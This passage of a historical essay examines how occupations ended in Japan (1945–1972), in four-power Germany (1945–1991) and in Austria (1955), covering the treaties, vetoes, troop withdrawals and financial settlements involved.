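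The Soviet Union also had a veto, but it could do less with it. It could stop the Far Eastern Commission from voting to dissolve itself, but it could not use the commission to prolong the occupation, because the commission had no troops and its members had agreed to respect the American chain of command.

### Truman removes MacArthur

MacArthur also commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, where war had broken out in June 1950. That December President Harry Truman ordered that Washington clear all public statements on foreign and military policy. On 24 March 1951 newspapers carried a statement by MacArthur on China's military weaknesses, and on 5 April a leading Republican congressman published a letter from MacArthur calling for "maximum counter force" in Korea. Truman's diary for that month, held by the Truman Library (1951), records that all four of his closest advisers on the matter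 agreed that MacArthur should go. They included George Marshall, the secretary of defense, and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

On 11 April 1951 Truman dismissed MacArthur from all four of his commands, including Supreme Commander in Japan. The order, printed in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President* (1951), required him to hand over command to General Matthew Ridgway "effective at once". MacArthur obeyed and flew home within days.

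MacArthur had governed more than 80 million people for five and a half years, and many Americans admired him more than they did Truman. But he could not keep his post when Truman dismissed him, because his soldiers were Americans whose careers and pay depended on the US government. The East India Company's officers had been far harder to command. Although the Supreme Commander formally served all the Allies, Truman gave the dismissal order as president and commander in chief of the American forces.

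Truman's dismissal of MacArthur had little to do with Japan, and Ridgway took over the same powers and held them for another year. Truman could replace the Supreme Commander in a day, but ending the occupation meant ending the state of war between Japan and dozens of countries, and his advisers had been arguing about how to do that since 1949.

### The generals' objections

In December 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, called a peace treaty premature. They insisted that American forces stay in Japan after any treaty, and that the Soviet Union and China's new Communist government take part in it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought neither country would ever accept the American forces. According to the Truman Library's *Japanese Peace Treaty* (1950), he told the chiefs at a meeting on 24 April 1950 that "premature" was a masterpiece of understatement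 because their conditions made a treaty impossible.

The chiefs had serious reasons to wait. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the navy, argued that the United States had to hold a line of islands through Japan, Okinawa and the Philippines or fall back to Guam and the Philippines. General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, worried that the garrison on Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, was so thin that Soviet troops could land unopposed in many places. He had heard that MacArthur expected to keep only a token force after a treaty.

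Acheson replied that the State Department had no wish to reduce the garrison and would try to obtain whatever rights the military really needed. He was concerned that the situation in Japan was getting worse, because the Japanese had recovered from the shock of defeat and increasingly wanted to be free of military control. Any occupation, he said, "however ably conducted, begins after a certain time to run downhill", and the occupier then has to secure its military needs through a new agreement and give something in return. He did not want American bases in a country with a hostile population.

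Tracy Voorhees, the under secretary of the army, had proposed a compromise in March. The United States would sign a treaty on political and economic matters with friendly countries, but the occupation's system of control and the Supreme Commander's reserve powers would continue. The Western Allies later kept similar reserved rights in West Germany. Acheson thought Voorhees gave too much weight to the legal arguments the Soviet Union might make against a treaty, since the Soviets would invent a legal right if they needed one.

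Cost seems to have had little influence on the decision. The United States was paying for a garrison and for aid to Japan, but nobody at the meeting argued for leaving because of the expense. The Allies later waived their claims against Japan for the direct military costs of the occupation. A government that wanted mainly to save money would have cared more about the size of the garrison, which Acheson was content to let the military decide.

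### Korea and Dulles

The Korean War gave both sides new arguments. The military needed its bases in Japan more than before and feared losing the freedom to use them while the fighting lasted. The State Department thought the war made it more urgent to secure Japan as a willing ally. A month after the war began, Truman agreed that it was important to get on with a treaty, as Acheson (1950) noted in *Memorandum of Conversation with President*.

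Truman put John Foster Dulles, a Republican lawyer, in charge of the peace treaty negotiations in January 1951. Dulles's instructions, enclosed with a letter from Acheson (1951), *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Defense (Marshall)*, were to go ahead without waiting for the military situation in Korea to improve. The Joint Chiefs could approve this because the treaty would bind the United States only after US ratification, so Washington could sign it and still decide when the occupation ended.

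The State Department's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions* records that Dulles met the chiefs again soon after MacArthur's dismissal. He wanted to move quickly because many Japanese believed that MacArthur had supported a treaty and the Pentagon had opposed it. Bradley still wanted to delay the treaty until the fighting in Korea ended. He also feared that the Soviet Union would refuse to sign and then claim its own right to occupy Japan. By mid-May, he said, the United States would have only two divisions in Japan, half the minimum it considered safe.

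Dulles answered that the treaty was still a year away and that Japan could agree to give American forces the same rights for as long as the Korean War lasted. He said a treaty would be worthless if the Americans had "to pound our fists" to get it. The Americans still had Japan's wholehearted support but could quickly lose it. His case was stronger because the garrison was small, which made the occupation depend heavily on Japanese officials continuing to cooperate.

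### The San Francisco treaty

Japan and forty-eight Allied states signed the peace treaty in San Francisco on 8 September 1951. Article 1 ended the state of war and recognized "the full sovereignty of the Japanese people over Japan and its territorial waters" ["The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Peace with Japan* (1951)]. Article 6 required all occupation forces to leave as soon as possible, and within 90 days at most, but allowed foreign forces to stay under an agreement with Japan.

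Article 23 of the *Treaty of Peace with Japan* (1951) provides that the treaty would take effect once Japan and a majority of eleven named states, including the United States, had ratified it. The list had eight of the Far Eastern Commission's eleven original members but left out the Soviet Union, China and India, so none of them could delay the end of the occupation. The treaty came into force on 28 April 1952, two years and four days after Acheson told the chiefs that it would probably take two years.

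The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia attended the conference but refused to sign. India, Burma and Yugoslavia turned down their invitations. The United States and Britain could not agree on which Chinese government to invite, so they invited neither. They also did not invite either Korean government to sign. Japan made peace separately with the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan and with India in 1952, and ended its state of war with the Soviet Union in 1956.

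The Soviet Union refused to sign the treaty, but it had no troops on Japan's main islands, so its refusal did not stop the treaty. In Austria, where it did have troops, the occupation could not end without its agreement. Bradley had feared that the Soviet Union would send troops to Japan after refusing to sign, but it did not.

Japan accepted some lasting obligations. It recognized the occupation authorities' acts as valid and gave up any claims arising from them. It also had to carry out the sentences Allied war crimes courts had imposed on Japanese prisoners held in Japan, and could not pardon or parole them without the consent of the governments concerned.

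### The security treaty

On the same day, Japan and the United States signed the agreement that let American forces stay. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida alone signed for Japan. Article I of the *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951), in "The World and Japan" Database, gave the United States the right to keep land, air and sea forces "in and about Japan". The United States could use them to keep the peace in the Far East and to defend Japan, but had no clear duty to defend it. Japan could not give bases to any other country without American consent. The treaty would expire only when both governments thought other security arrangements could replace it.

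American forces could also help to put down large-scale riots in Japan, but only if the Japanese government expressly asked for help and an outside power had caused the riots. The Japanese negotiators had requested the condition about an outside power, according to Fearey's *Minutes—Dulles Mission Staff Meeting February 7*. This power was much narrower than the Supreme Commander's right to use force as he saw fit, but it still meant that foreign troops could act against Japanese citizens. An earlier draft, published by the State Department, had stated that the forces would have no authority to intervene in Japan's internal affairs, but the final treaty omitted that sentence.

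The two governments put the detailed terms, such as which bases the Americans could use, in an administrative agreement of 28 February 1952. According to Fearey's minutes, the Japanese accepted the American proposals almost unchanged. They agreed because the Diet, Japan's parliament, would vote on the treaty, while the Cabinet alone could approve the administrative agreement. The Diet therefore had no vote on some of the terms that mattered most to people living near the bases.

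In 1960 the president sent the Senate a new treaty, the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (U.S. Senate, 1960), which replaced the old one that year. It dropped the provision on riots and the American veto over Japan granting bases to other countries, and it committed the United States to act if anyone attacked territory under Japanese administration. After ten years, either country could end it with a year's notice. Huge crowds in Japan protested against it, partly because it kept the American bases.

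### Okinawa until 1972

Okinawa is the largest of the Ryukyu Islands, which American forces had captured in 1945. The Joint Chiefs wanted to act there without restriction, and Dulles told them the peace treaty gave them everything they had asked for. Under Article 3, Japan would accept any American proposal to place the Ryukyus and some other islands under a United Nations trusteeship, with the United States as the only administrator. Until the United Nations acted on such a proposal, the United States could exercise "all and any powers of administration, legislation and jurisdiction" over the islands and their people.

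Article 3 of the peace treaty let the United States govern Okinawa and nearby islands pending an American proposal to place them under United Nations trusteeship. The United States never made the proposal, so an arrangement that looked temporary lasted for twenty years. The article set no deadline, and neither Japan nor the islanders could force the United States to act. Okinawans elected a legislature, but American officials could veto its laws.

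The United States returned some of the northern Ryukyus in 1953 and the Bonin Islands in 1968. By then, many Okinawans were demanding a return to Japanese rule, and American officials feared that refusing would endanger their bases throughout Japan. Acheson had made much the same argument about the main islands in 1950. The United States handed over Okinawa on 15 May 1972 but kept its bases there, which then came under the 1960 treaty. Japan agreed to pay $320 million, partly for American assets on the islands. According to Facts and Details' *Japan's Postwar Defense Policy*, which reprints text from the Library of Congress, Okinawa's return helped improve Japanese views of the United States.

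### Sovereignty restored, or only a new legal title?

One can read the events of 1952 as a real restoration of sovereignty or as a change of legal title that left the same force in place. The best evidence for a real restoration is that American commanders lost their authority over the Japanese government. Before 28 April 1952, the Supreme Commander could give it any order and enforce it. Afterwards, his successors commanded only their own forces and could act against rioters only at Japan's request. Japan also used its independence to negotiate better terms in 1960.

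The argument that only the title changed rests mainly on how Japan came to agree to the bases. Japan negotiated while disarmed and still occupied, and it had little hope of a treaty without the bases because the Joint Chiefs had made them a condition. According to Fearey's *Minutes—Dulles Mission Staff Meeting February 1*, Dulles avoided speaking of the "retention" of American forces in case it suggested that the occupation would continue.

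American officials disagreed about what the Japanese wanted. At the April 1950 meeting, Voorhees was convinced that almost all Japanese would welcome American forces. W. Walton Butterworth, a State Department official, reported that opinion was turning against the bases and that opposition leaders had publicly rejected them. Both may have been partly right, because people can want protection and still dislike having soldiers nearby.

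The government of the main islands regained real sovereignty. Japan's consent to US bases was weak in 1951, because refusing them would probably have prolonged the occupation. It became more meaningful after 1970, when Japan could end the security treaty with a year's notice, and no Japanese government has chosen to do so. In Okinawa, even the legal transfer did not happen until 1972.

Japan therefore regained its government because the United States, which had more usable force throughout, decided to give it up. The United States kept the bases it cared about most, whereas all the occupying troops left Austria in 1955. Japan has never asked the American forces to leave, so whether it could make them go is untested.

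## Four-power rights in Germany, 1945–1991

In Japan, one state commanded nearly all the occupying troops and could decide for itself when to stop governing. Germany had four occupiers, each with its own army, who ruled jointly through a council that could act only unanimously. The council stopped working after the Soviet Union walked out in March 1948, but the legal rights behind it lasted until March 1991. In the meantime, the four powers handed ordinary government to two German states. The last Soviet troops left in 1994, after Germany had agreed to pay 12 billion marks towards their departure.

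### Four commanders and no German government

On 5 June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France assumed "supreme authority with respect to Germany", including the powers of every German government down to the town councils. They did so because, according to the *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany* (1945), in CVCE's online archive of European history, Germany had no central government able to keep order or meet the victors' demands. The Allies had arrested Germany's last ministers two weeks earlier, whereas MacArthur could govern Japan through its existing ministers. The four powers set no date for returning this authority. They would settle Germany's borders and status later, and the Germans had no right to take part.

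The Americans, British and Soviets had agreed in London in November 1944, before France joined them, on how to use this authority. Their *Agreement between the Allies on Control Machinery in Germany* (CVCE, 1944) made each commander-in-chief supreme in his own zone, acting on instructions from his government. The commanders would jointly decide matters affecting Germany as a whole, as the Allied Control Council. They would meet at least once every ten days and take turns in the chair, and their decisions had to be unanimous.

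The council had no troops or territory of its own. When its members failed to agree, each could go on governing his zone, so a government that lost patience with the council gave up little by obstructing it. France was the first to do so. It was not invited to the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, where the other three powers agreed to set up central German departments for finance, transport and other matters. That autumn, France blocked the departments in the council. The four powers relaxed the unanimity rule for most laws in Austria in 1946 but kept it in Germany.

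The London agreement covered only the "initial period" of the occupation, when Germany would be carrying out the terms of its surrender. The Allies left any later period to a separate agreement, which they never reached. They set no end date for the initial period and did not specify what would happen if it ended without a new agreement, so the limit was not a real sunset clause.

### The walk-out of 20 March 1948

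By early 1948 the Americans and British had merged the economies of their zones, and they and France were discussing a West German state at a conference in London. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the Soviet commander and the council's chairman for the month, called its eighty-second meeting. Robert Murphy, the American political adviser in Germany, reported in *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary* (1948) that three days before the meeting a committee had found no regular business for it.

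Sokolovsky demanded to know what the Western powers had decided in London and what instructions they had received. The Americans and British answered that the conference had only made recommendations and that no instructions had arrived. The British member complained that the Soviets did not tell the council what they were doing in their own zone either. Sokolovsky then read a prepared statement, declared the meeting adjourned and left with his whole delegation. The other three members stayed and agreed that a chairman could not properly end a meeting on his own.

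In *Statement by Vassili Sokolovsky* (1948), Sokolovsky declared that the council "virtually no longer exists as the supreme body of authority in Germany" and blamed the Western powers for its end. He also said that anything they did in their zones to carry out the London decisions was unlawful, because only the four powers together could decide such questions. That objection makes sense only if the four-power agreements that created the council were still binding after it had virtually ceased to exist.

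The Western governments needed that law too. They had garrisons in Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone, and claimed the right to keep them there as victors who shared supreme authority over Germany. If that authority had ended with the council, the Soviet Union could have told them to withdraw. Any member could still have called another meeting, but none did, and the council could decide nothing without a Soviet vote.

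From June 1948 to May 1949 the Soviet Union blockaded the land and water routes to western Berlin, and the Western powers supplied it by air. Their planes flew along corridors that the Control Council had approved in 1945. Officers of all four powers managed this traffic from the Berlin Air Safety Centre, which occupied a few rooms in the council's otherwise empty building until the end of 1990.

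### West Germany gets its government back in stages

In April 1949 the three Western foreign ministers agreed on how to supervise the new West German state, as recorded in *Decisions of the Conference of the Foreign Ministers* (1949), in the online collection German History in Documents and Images. Under the Occupation Statute, which took effect that September, the federal and state governments had full powers except in reserved fields such as disarmament, foreign affairs, foreign trade and Ruhr industry. The occupiers could also take back full authority if they thought this essential to security or democratic government. The statute required them to review it within eighteen months, but not to end it.

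A three-member Allied High Commission replaced the military governors. It avoided the Control Council's worst problem, the need for unanimity, because it could settle most questions by majority vote. Only approving changes to the West German constitution required a unanimous vote. On foreign trade controls that might cost American taxpayers money, each government's voting weight depended on how much money it was providing to Germany.

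German laws came into force twenty-one days after the occupiers received them unless the High Commission disapproved. A commissioner in the minority could appeal to his own government. An appeal usually delayed a law by no more than twenty-one days, but a majority decision that altered an agreement between the three governments on disarmament or the Ruhr could not take effect until all three accepted it.

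The occupiers loosened the statute in 1951 and let West Germany set up a foreign ministry. In May 1952 they signed a convention to end the occupation regime. The convention took three years to come into force because they had tied it to a plan for a European army, which the French parliament rejected in 1954. West Germany joined NATO instead.

The amended convention took effect on 5 May 1955. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on Relations between the Three Powers* (1959), revoked the Occupation Statute, abolished the High Commission and gave West Germany "the full authority of a sovereign State over its internal and external affairs". But under the next article, the three powers kept their rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole, including reunification, because there was still no peace settlement.

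The convention barred every court from hearing disputes about these reserved rights, including the tribunal it set up to hear other disputes under the convention. That tribunal had nine judges: three from the Western powers, three from West Germany and three neutral. The four signatories would review the convention if Germany reunited and any of them requested it, but they could change it only by mutual agreement.

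The Western powers also kept the right to protect their troops in Germany, including during serious public disorder, until German authorities had similar powers under German law. The West German parliament passed emergency laws granting those powers in May 1968, despite large protests. Many of the protesters remembered how emergency powers had helped to destroy German democracy in the early 1930s. The three Western powers confirmed that their own right would end when the laws took effect, which happened on 28 June.

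The Germans could end this Allied power by amending their constitution, without the Allies having to pass anything. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, which took the Germans thirteen years to secure. They could not end the Allied rights concerning Berlin and reunification in this way.

### East Germany and Berlin

The Soviet Union handed over its zone by similar steps. In October 1949 it passed administration to the new East German government and replaced its military administration with a control commission. In March 1954 it declared East Germany free to run its own internal and external affairs, but kept whatever functions it needed for security or to meet its obligations under the four-power agreements. On 20 September 1955, a few months after the Western conventions took effect, the Soviet Union and East Germany signed a treaty on East Germany's sovereignty. Soviet troops stayed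 with East Germany's consent, and the Soviet Union kept control of Western military traffic to Berlin.

East and West Germany had formally become sovereign in much the same way and in the same year, but the East German government depended far more on its former occupier. Soviet tanks had put down a workers' uprising against it in June 1953, and it had never faced a free election.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to end the Western rights in Berlin on his own. In November 1958 he declared the four-power agreements on the city void and gave the Western governments six months to agree that it would become a demilitarized "free city". If they refused, he would let East Germany control the routes into the city. The Western governments replied that one party could not cancel rights belonging to the others, and the deadline passed in May 1959 with nothing changed. The Soviet Union had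 many times more troops around Berlin than the Western powers had inside it, but trying to drive the Western troops out could have led to nuclear war.

East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, but Western troops could still cross it. In September 1971 ambassadors of the four powers met in the Control Council's old building and signed an agreement that eased travel to West Berlin and left their own rights unchanged. Those rights had lasted longer than the powers first expected, but most West Berliners wanted them kept because they depended on them for protection from the Soviet army.

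### The Two Plus Four Treaty

East Germany opened the Berlin Wall in November 1989, and within months its government was losing control of the country. On 10 February 1990 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed that the German people alone had the right to decide whether to live in one state (Frowein 1992, *The Reunification of Germany*). But the four powers still had a legal say in the matter. On 13 February the two German states and the four powers agreed to negotiate, and on 12 September they signed the Two Plus Four Treaty.

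The *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (UK Foreign Office, 1991) fixed the borders of the united country as those of West Germany, East Germany and Berlin. It required Germany to confirm its border with Poland in a separate treaty and never to claim territory from any other state. These terms mattered a great deal to Poland, which had received large areas of eastern Germany in 1945 and took part in one of the meetings.

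The two German governments repeated their promise not to make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and said it would also bind a united Germany. They also promised to cut their combined forces from well over half a million to 370,000 within three to four years. West Germany had first announced this limit on 30 August at European arms control talks in Vienna. The treaty quoted the announcement and the four powers only took note of it, so Germany could present the limit as its own contribution to a wider agreement.

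Soviet forces would leave by the end of 1994. Until then, American, British and French troops could stay in Berlin if Germany asked them to. Afterwards, German units assigned to NATO could move into the former East Germany, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons could not be stationed or deployed there. The negotiators argued about the word "deployed" until the night before the signing, then left its meaning to the German government, which promised to interpret it "in a reasonable and responsible way". Germany could also choose its alliances, so the whole country could belong to NATO.

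Article 7 of the treaty ended the four powers' rights and responsibilities over Berlin and Germany as a whole and dissolved "all related Four Power institutions". These included the Control Council, which Sokolovsky had walked out of almost forty-three years before the treaty came into force.

### Suspension before ratification

The two German states were due to unite on 3 October 1990, but the treaty would take effect only once united Germany and all four powers had ratified it. Germany might therefore have had to wait months for full sovereignty. To avoid this, the four foreign ministers declared in New York on 1 October that their countries' rights, and the institutions based on them, would be suspended from unification until the treaty came into force.

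The three Western powers and West Germany treated the 1955 arrangements in the same way. In notes dated 27 September, published in *Documents Relating to Germany's Unification* (1991), West Germany proposed that the convention on their relations be suspended along with the four-power rights and end when they did. Some clauses of a related convention would stay in force, including one under which rights and obligations created by the occupation authorities remained valid. Japan had accepted a similar obligation in 1951.

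The suspension proved a wise precaution. Soviet conservatives attacked the treaty, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister who had signed it, resigned in December. The Soviet parliament approved it only in March 1991. The Soviet ratification, the last of the five, reached the German government on 15 March, and the treaty came into force that day.

If the Soviet parliament had rejected the treaty, the four powers would still have held their rights in law, and nobody had agreed on what should happen to those rights then. But the rights had already been suspended for five months while Germany governed itself, and the other three powers did not want to resume them. Without the suspension, a slow parliament would have prolonged the four powers' authority in practice, not just the uncertainty about rights that nobody was using.

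### The money and the troops

In the last days before the signing, Kohl and Gorbachev bargained by telephone over money, which the treaty did not mention. On 7 September Kohl offered 8 billion marks. Gorbachev thought this far too little, and on 10 September they settled on 12 billion (about $8 billion at the time) plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion. The two governments signed the financial agreement on 9 October.

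| Purpose of the German payment | Billion marks |
|---|---|
| Housing in the Soviet Union for returning troops | 7.8 |
| Cost of keeping the troops in Germany until they left | 3.0 |
| Transport home | 1.0 |
| Retraining for civilian work | 0.2 |
| Total | 12.0 |

About 338,000 soldiers left, along with some 208,000 family members and civilian employees. The 12 billion marks came to around 35,500 marks per soldier. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over the withdrawal. In December 1992, Germany promised another 550 million marks in return for a faster departure, and Russia finished on 31 August 1994, four months early.

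In substance, Germany bought out the Soviet Union, although the payments were officially for housing and transport. Britain, by contrast, had openly bought the Niger Company's administrative powers. The Soviet Union had an army in Germany and a legal right to be consulted about the country's future, and it gave up both as part of a settlement that brought it a large sum.

### Why Moscow agreed

Gorbachev could have refused to sign, since no foreign army was about to drive the Soviet troops out. Some of his officials wanted him to hold out for more. Valentin Falin, a former ambassador to West Germany, argued against letting a united Germany into NATO.

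By the summer of 1990, the Soviet troops in East Germany had very little left to protect. Gorbachev had kept them in their barracks when East Germans protested in the autumn of 1989, and in March 1990 voters gave the most support to a coalition that wanted rapid unification. He could have left the troops in place, but to restore a friendly government he would have had to use them against 16 million people, which would have ended his policy of cooperation with the West.

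Keeping the garrison had also become expensive. East Germany adopted the West German mark on 1 July 1990, so the Soviet army now needed hard currency for local purchases, and Moscow was running short of it. West Germany was already covering much of this cost and had guaranteed a bank loan of 5 billion marks to the Soviet Union. Blocking unification would have put such help at risk.

The limits on German forces and weapons, and NATO's declaration in July that it no longer regarded the Soviet bloc as an enemy, made withdrawal easier for Gorbachev to defend at home. It is hard to say how much the 12 billion marks helped. Gorbachev had accepted in July that a united Germany could belong to NATO and that his troops would leave within three to four years, well before he and Kohl agreed on the sum. The money therefore explains the timing of the signature and the orderly withdrawal better than it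 explains the decision to leave. But Gorbachev certainly expected German help when he made that decision, so the payment was not an afterthought.

The Soviet Union had more soldiers and tanks in East Germany than the Germans did, but its usable force was much smaller because Gorbachev was unwilling to fire on civilians to keep the territory.

### Paralysis and abolition

The Control Council's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could stop its work by staying away. Ending four-power authority also required agreement, which made it very hard to abolish lawfully. When the council could not agree on a decision, each commander governed his own zone, but the four powers kept their rights as long as they could not agree on a peace settlement. Deadlock in the Security Council has kept a United Nations mandate in force in Kosovo in much the same way.

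If the Allies had given their rights a sunset clause in 1945, with renewal requiring the consent of all four powers, the Soviet Union could have ended the Western powers' rights in Berlin without using force, by refusing to renew them. A sunset clause is safest when its drafters have also agreed on what will replace the body, and in 1945 the four powers had very different ideas about that.

A unanimity rule also gives the most reluctant member the strongest bargaining position. In 1990 Germany needed the signatures of all four powers. The Soviet Union had the most to lose and had troops in Germany, and it received billions of marks around the time it signed. The other three powers signed the same treaty without a comparable payment.

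## The Austrian State Treaty of 1955

The four powers that occupied Germany also occupied Austria, but they left Austria in the autumn of 1955, about thirty-five years before they gave up their rights in Germany. They withdrew together, although the Soviet Union and the three Western powers were rivals and neither side could force the other to leave. Until then, they supervised an elected Austrian government under a voting rule that let that government pass hundreds of laws the Soviet Union opposed.

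### The Second Control Agreement

Germany annexed Austria in 1938. In November 1943 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declared the annexation void and said they wanted to see Austria free again. In 1945 they and France divided the country into four zones and shared Vienna, which lay inside the Soviet zone. Their agreement of 4 July 1945, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Austria (Allied Control)* (1946), set up an Allied Commission headed by a council of four military commissioners. As on the Control Council in Germany, each commissioner commanded his own zone and the council's decisions had to be unanimous.

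Unlike Germany, Austria soon had a national government. In the election of November 1945 the Communists won only 4 of the 165 seats in parliament. The four powers had agreed to reconsider their role once there was a freely elected government, and on 28 June 1946 they signed the Second Control Agreement.

Under Article 6, Austria had to submit every law to the Allied Council. Constitutional laws needed the council's written approval, but any other law could take effect if the council did not object within thirty-one days. Article 12 still required the council's decisions to be unanimous, so it could object only if all four members agreed, a rule known as the reverse veto.

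If three powers accepted a law and the fourth opposed it, the law failed under the 1945 rule because the council could not approve it, but went through under the 1946 rule. According to Hansard (1946), the Austrian parliament proposed a constitutional amendment in December 1945 that failed because the occupiers did not all agree. It would have failed under the 1946 agreement too, since constitutional laws still needed the consent of all four powers.

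The Soviet Union gave up its veto over ordinary laws partly because it wanted a deal on Austrian oil. According to Country Studies' *The 1945 Election and Consolidation of the Austrian Government*, which reprints a Library of Congress study, the Soviets hoped to negotiate control of the oil directly with Austria and did not want the Western powers to veto the result. The Second Control Agreement therefore exempted treaties between Austria and any one of the four powers from the council's review. The Soviet Union never got its oil treaty, and the new rule worked against Soviet interests within weeks.

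### A law the Soviet Union could not veto

In early July 1946 the Soviet Union took over everything in its zone that it claimed as German property, including almost all of the Austrian oil industry. Austria responded with a law nationalizing the disputed assets, which took effect despite a Soviet attempt to veto it. The other three powers refused to object and said that Austria had wide latitude to decide which of its laws were constitutional.

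The Soviet Union had an arguable case. Article 1 of the agreement barred Austria from acting on certain matters without the Allied Commission's prior written consent, and Article 5 listed the disposal of German property among them. A reverse veto does not itself determine which laws it covers. The broader reading of its scope prevailed here because three of the four overseers sided with Austria.

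The Soviet Union prevented Austria from carrying out the law in the Soviet zone and kept the oil fields and factories there. The agreement let each commissioner act alone on German property in his own zone if the council took no action. The reverse veto stopped any one power from blocking a national law, but it could not remove that power's soldiers from the industrial sites they held.

The rule mattered a great deal for laws that did not depend on Soviet cooperation. By 1953 more than 550 had taken effect over Soviet objections, according to Country Studies. The four powers could still block a law they all objected to. JTA's *Jews in Austria Pleased with Big Four Veto of Pro-Nazi Law* reports that they vetoed one that would have made some Jewish owners living abroad return recovered property to the people who had acquired it under the Nazis.

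The council's own proposals still needed four votes. In August 1948 its members discussed a resolution to limit the occupiers' police and judicial powers over Austrians. They had already discussed it about a dozen times without result, according to the American chargé in Vienna (Yost, 1948, *The Chargé in Austria (Yost) to the Secretary of State*). Article 14 kept the agreement in force until all four powers revised or ended it, so although Austria could pass most laws against the wishes of three occupiers, any one of the four could prolong the occupation.

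### Eight years of negotiation

Deputies of the four foreign ministers began drafting a treaty in London in January 1947. They had met 260 times by 1953, according to Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*. For most of that time, the Austrians had only a right to be heard.

Yugoslavia claimed part of southern Austria with about 190,000 inhabitants, and the Soviet Union at first supported the claim. Stalin broke with the Yugoslav leader, Tito, in 1948, and a year later the Soviet Union withdrew its support. The four powers then agreed to keep Austria's borders unchanged and to protect its Slovene and Croat minorities in the treaty.

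German property was much harder to settle. At Potsdam in 1945, the Allies had given the Soviet Union the German assets in eastern Austria. But Germany had ruled Austria for seven years, and German owners had acquired a large part of its industry, sometimes by very doubtful means. The negotiators spent months trying to define a German asset legally and made no progress. The historian Robert Knight finds that the talks of 1947 and 1948 failed largely because a treaty seemed bound to leave a Soviet economic enclave in Austria, which the Western side thought too dangerous.

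Late in 1947 France proposed to bargain over sums and percentages instead. By June 1949 this had produced a compromise that Austria was ready to accept despite the cost. According to Stourzh (2022), in *Österreichs Weg zum Staatsvertrag und zur Neutralität*, the Americans then drew out the talks over details, and after that the Soviets stalled for years. He suggests that events in the second half of 1949, including the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China, gave both countries reasons to keep their troops in place. Only the British wanted a treaty throughout. The Korean War hardened positions further. In the early 1950s an Austrian film comedy imagined the country still under occupation in the year 2000.

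### After Stalin

Soon after Stalin died in March 1953, the Soviet Union stopped checking travellers at the edge of its zone and ended the censorship of letters. Julius Raab, who became Austrian chancellor that spring, was more willing than his predecessors to talk to Moscow. His government told the Soviets through India that Austria would join no military alliance and accept no foreign bases. The approach failed at the time because the Soviet Union still wanted a settlement in Germany first.

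The four foreign ministers met in Berlin in early 1954, and Austria took part as an equal for the first time. The British prime minister later told the Commons that the Western governments had offered to sign the treaty with all the Soviet amendments (Hansard, 1955). But Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, now also asked for an article neutralizing Austria, and proposed that all four powers keep some troops there until they had made peace with Germany. Neither Austria nor the Western powers could accept this. Austria wanted a treaty mainly to get the troops out, and the Western powers also feared that a treaty imposing neutrality on Austria would become a model for Germany.

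John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told Molotov privately in Berlin that the United States would not object if Austria chose to be another Switzerland. He then said much the same to the full conference. Neutrality that Austria chose for itself would set less of a precedent for Germany than neutrality imposed on it, and this distinction later made agreement possible.

In October 1954 the Western governments agreed to bring West Germany into NATO. That winter, according to Country Studies, each side feared that the other was about to absorb the part of Austria it occupied into its alliance. In February 1955 the Soviet Union unexpectedly signalled that it would discuss Austria separately from Germany. It kept asking what guarantee Austria could give against another union with Germany. In April Raab and three colleagues went to Moscow to negotiate.

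### What each side gave

The talks lasted from 12 to 15 April. The Soviets wanted neutrality on the Swiss model as their guarantee, and Molotov quoted Dulles in support of it. In return, the Soviets agreed to withdraw by the end of the year. They also offered Austria better terms for the property in their zone than it had been ready to accept in 1949.

| Soviet-held property | Compromise of 1949 | Moscow terms of 1955 |
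|---|---|---|
| Oil | The Soviet Union would keep fields equal to 60% of 1947 production for thirty years, and 60% of exploration rights | Austria would get everything back and deliver 10 million tons of crude over ten years |
| Danube Shipping Company in eastern Austria | The Soviet Union would keep it | Austria would buy it for $2 million |
| Other businesses and land | Austria would buy them for $150 million over six years | The same price, payable in goods |

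Molotov read the 1955 terms to the American ambassador, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Papers Past's *Austrian Oil for Soviet* reports that the oil deliveries were equal to almost 40 per cent of eastern Austria's output at the time. This was a heavy burden, but the deliveries would end after ten years and leave no Soviet company on Austrian soil. The Soviet Union later reduced the total to 6 million tons.

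The Soviet Union, like the British chartered companies, received a buyout, and the people it had governed had to produce the goods used as payment. The Western powers handed over the German property in their zones without charge, though Austria separately promised to compensate some Western firms. Marshall Plan aid had helped Austria's economy recover enough to make the deliveries, so the United States indirectly bore some of the cost.

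The Western governments received the full Moscow text only on 29 April, according to *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (1992), the journal of the Austrian State Archives. The text caused immediate trouble because Austria had promised not to transfer the oil assets to foreign owners, and Western oil companies had claims on some of them. The five governments still settled the final treaty text within two weeks and signed it in Vienna on 15 May 1955.

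The historian Günter Bischof notes that the vast majority of the treaty deals with property. The *State Treaty for the Re-establishment of an Independent and Democratic Austria* (CVCE, 1955) still contains the 1949 terms in full in Article 22, but an annex replaces them with the Moscow terms. The treaty also bans union with Germany and forbids Austria to have guided missiles, submarines or guns with a range of more than 30 kilometres. Like four-power rights in Germany, these military limits had no end date. Austria could change them only by agreement with the four powers or, after joining the United Nations, with the Security Council.

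### Ninety days, then neutrality

The treaty could take effect only when Austria and all four occupiers had ratified it. France was the last to do so, on 27 July 1955. The Second Control Agreement ended that day and the Allied Council stopped work. Article 20 gave all four armies ninety days to leave, until 25 October. During that time Austria was sovereign, but the foreign troops on its soil kept the same privileges as before.

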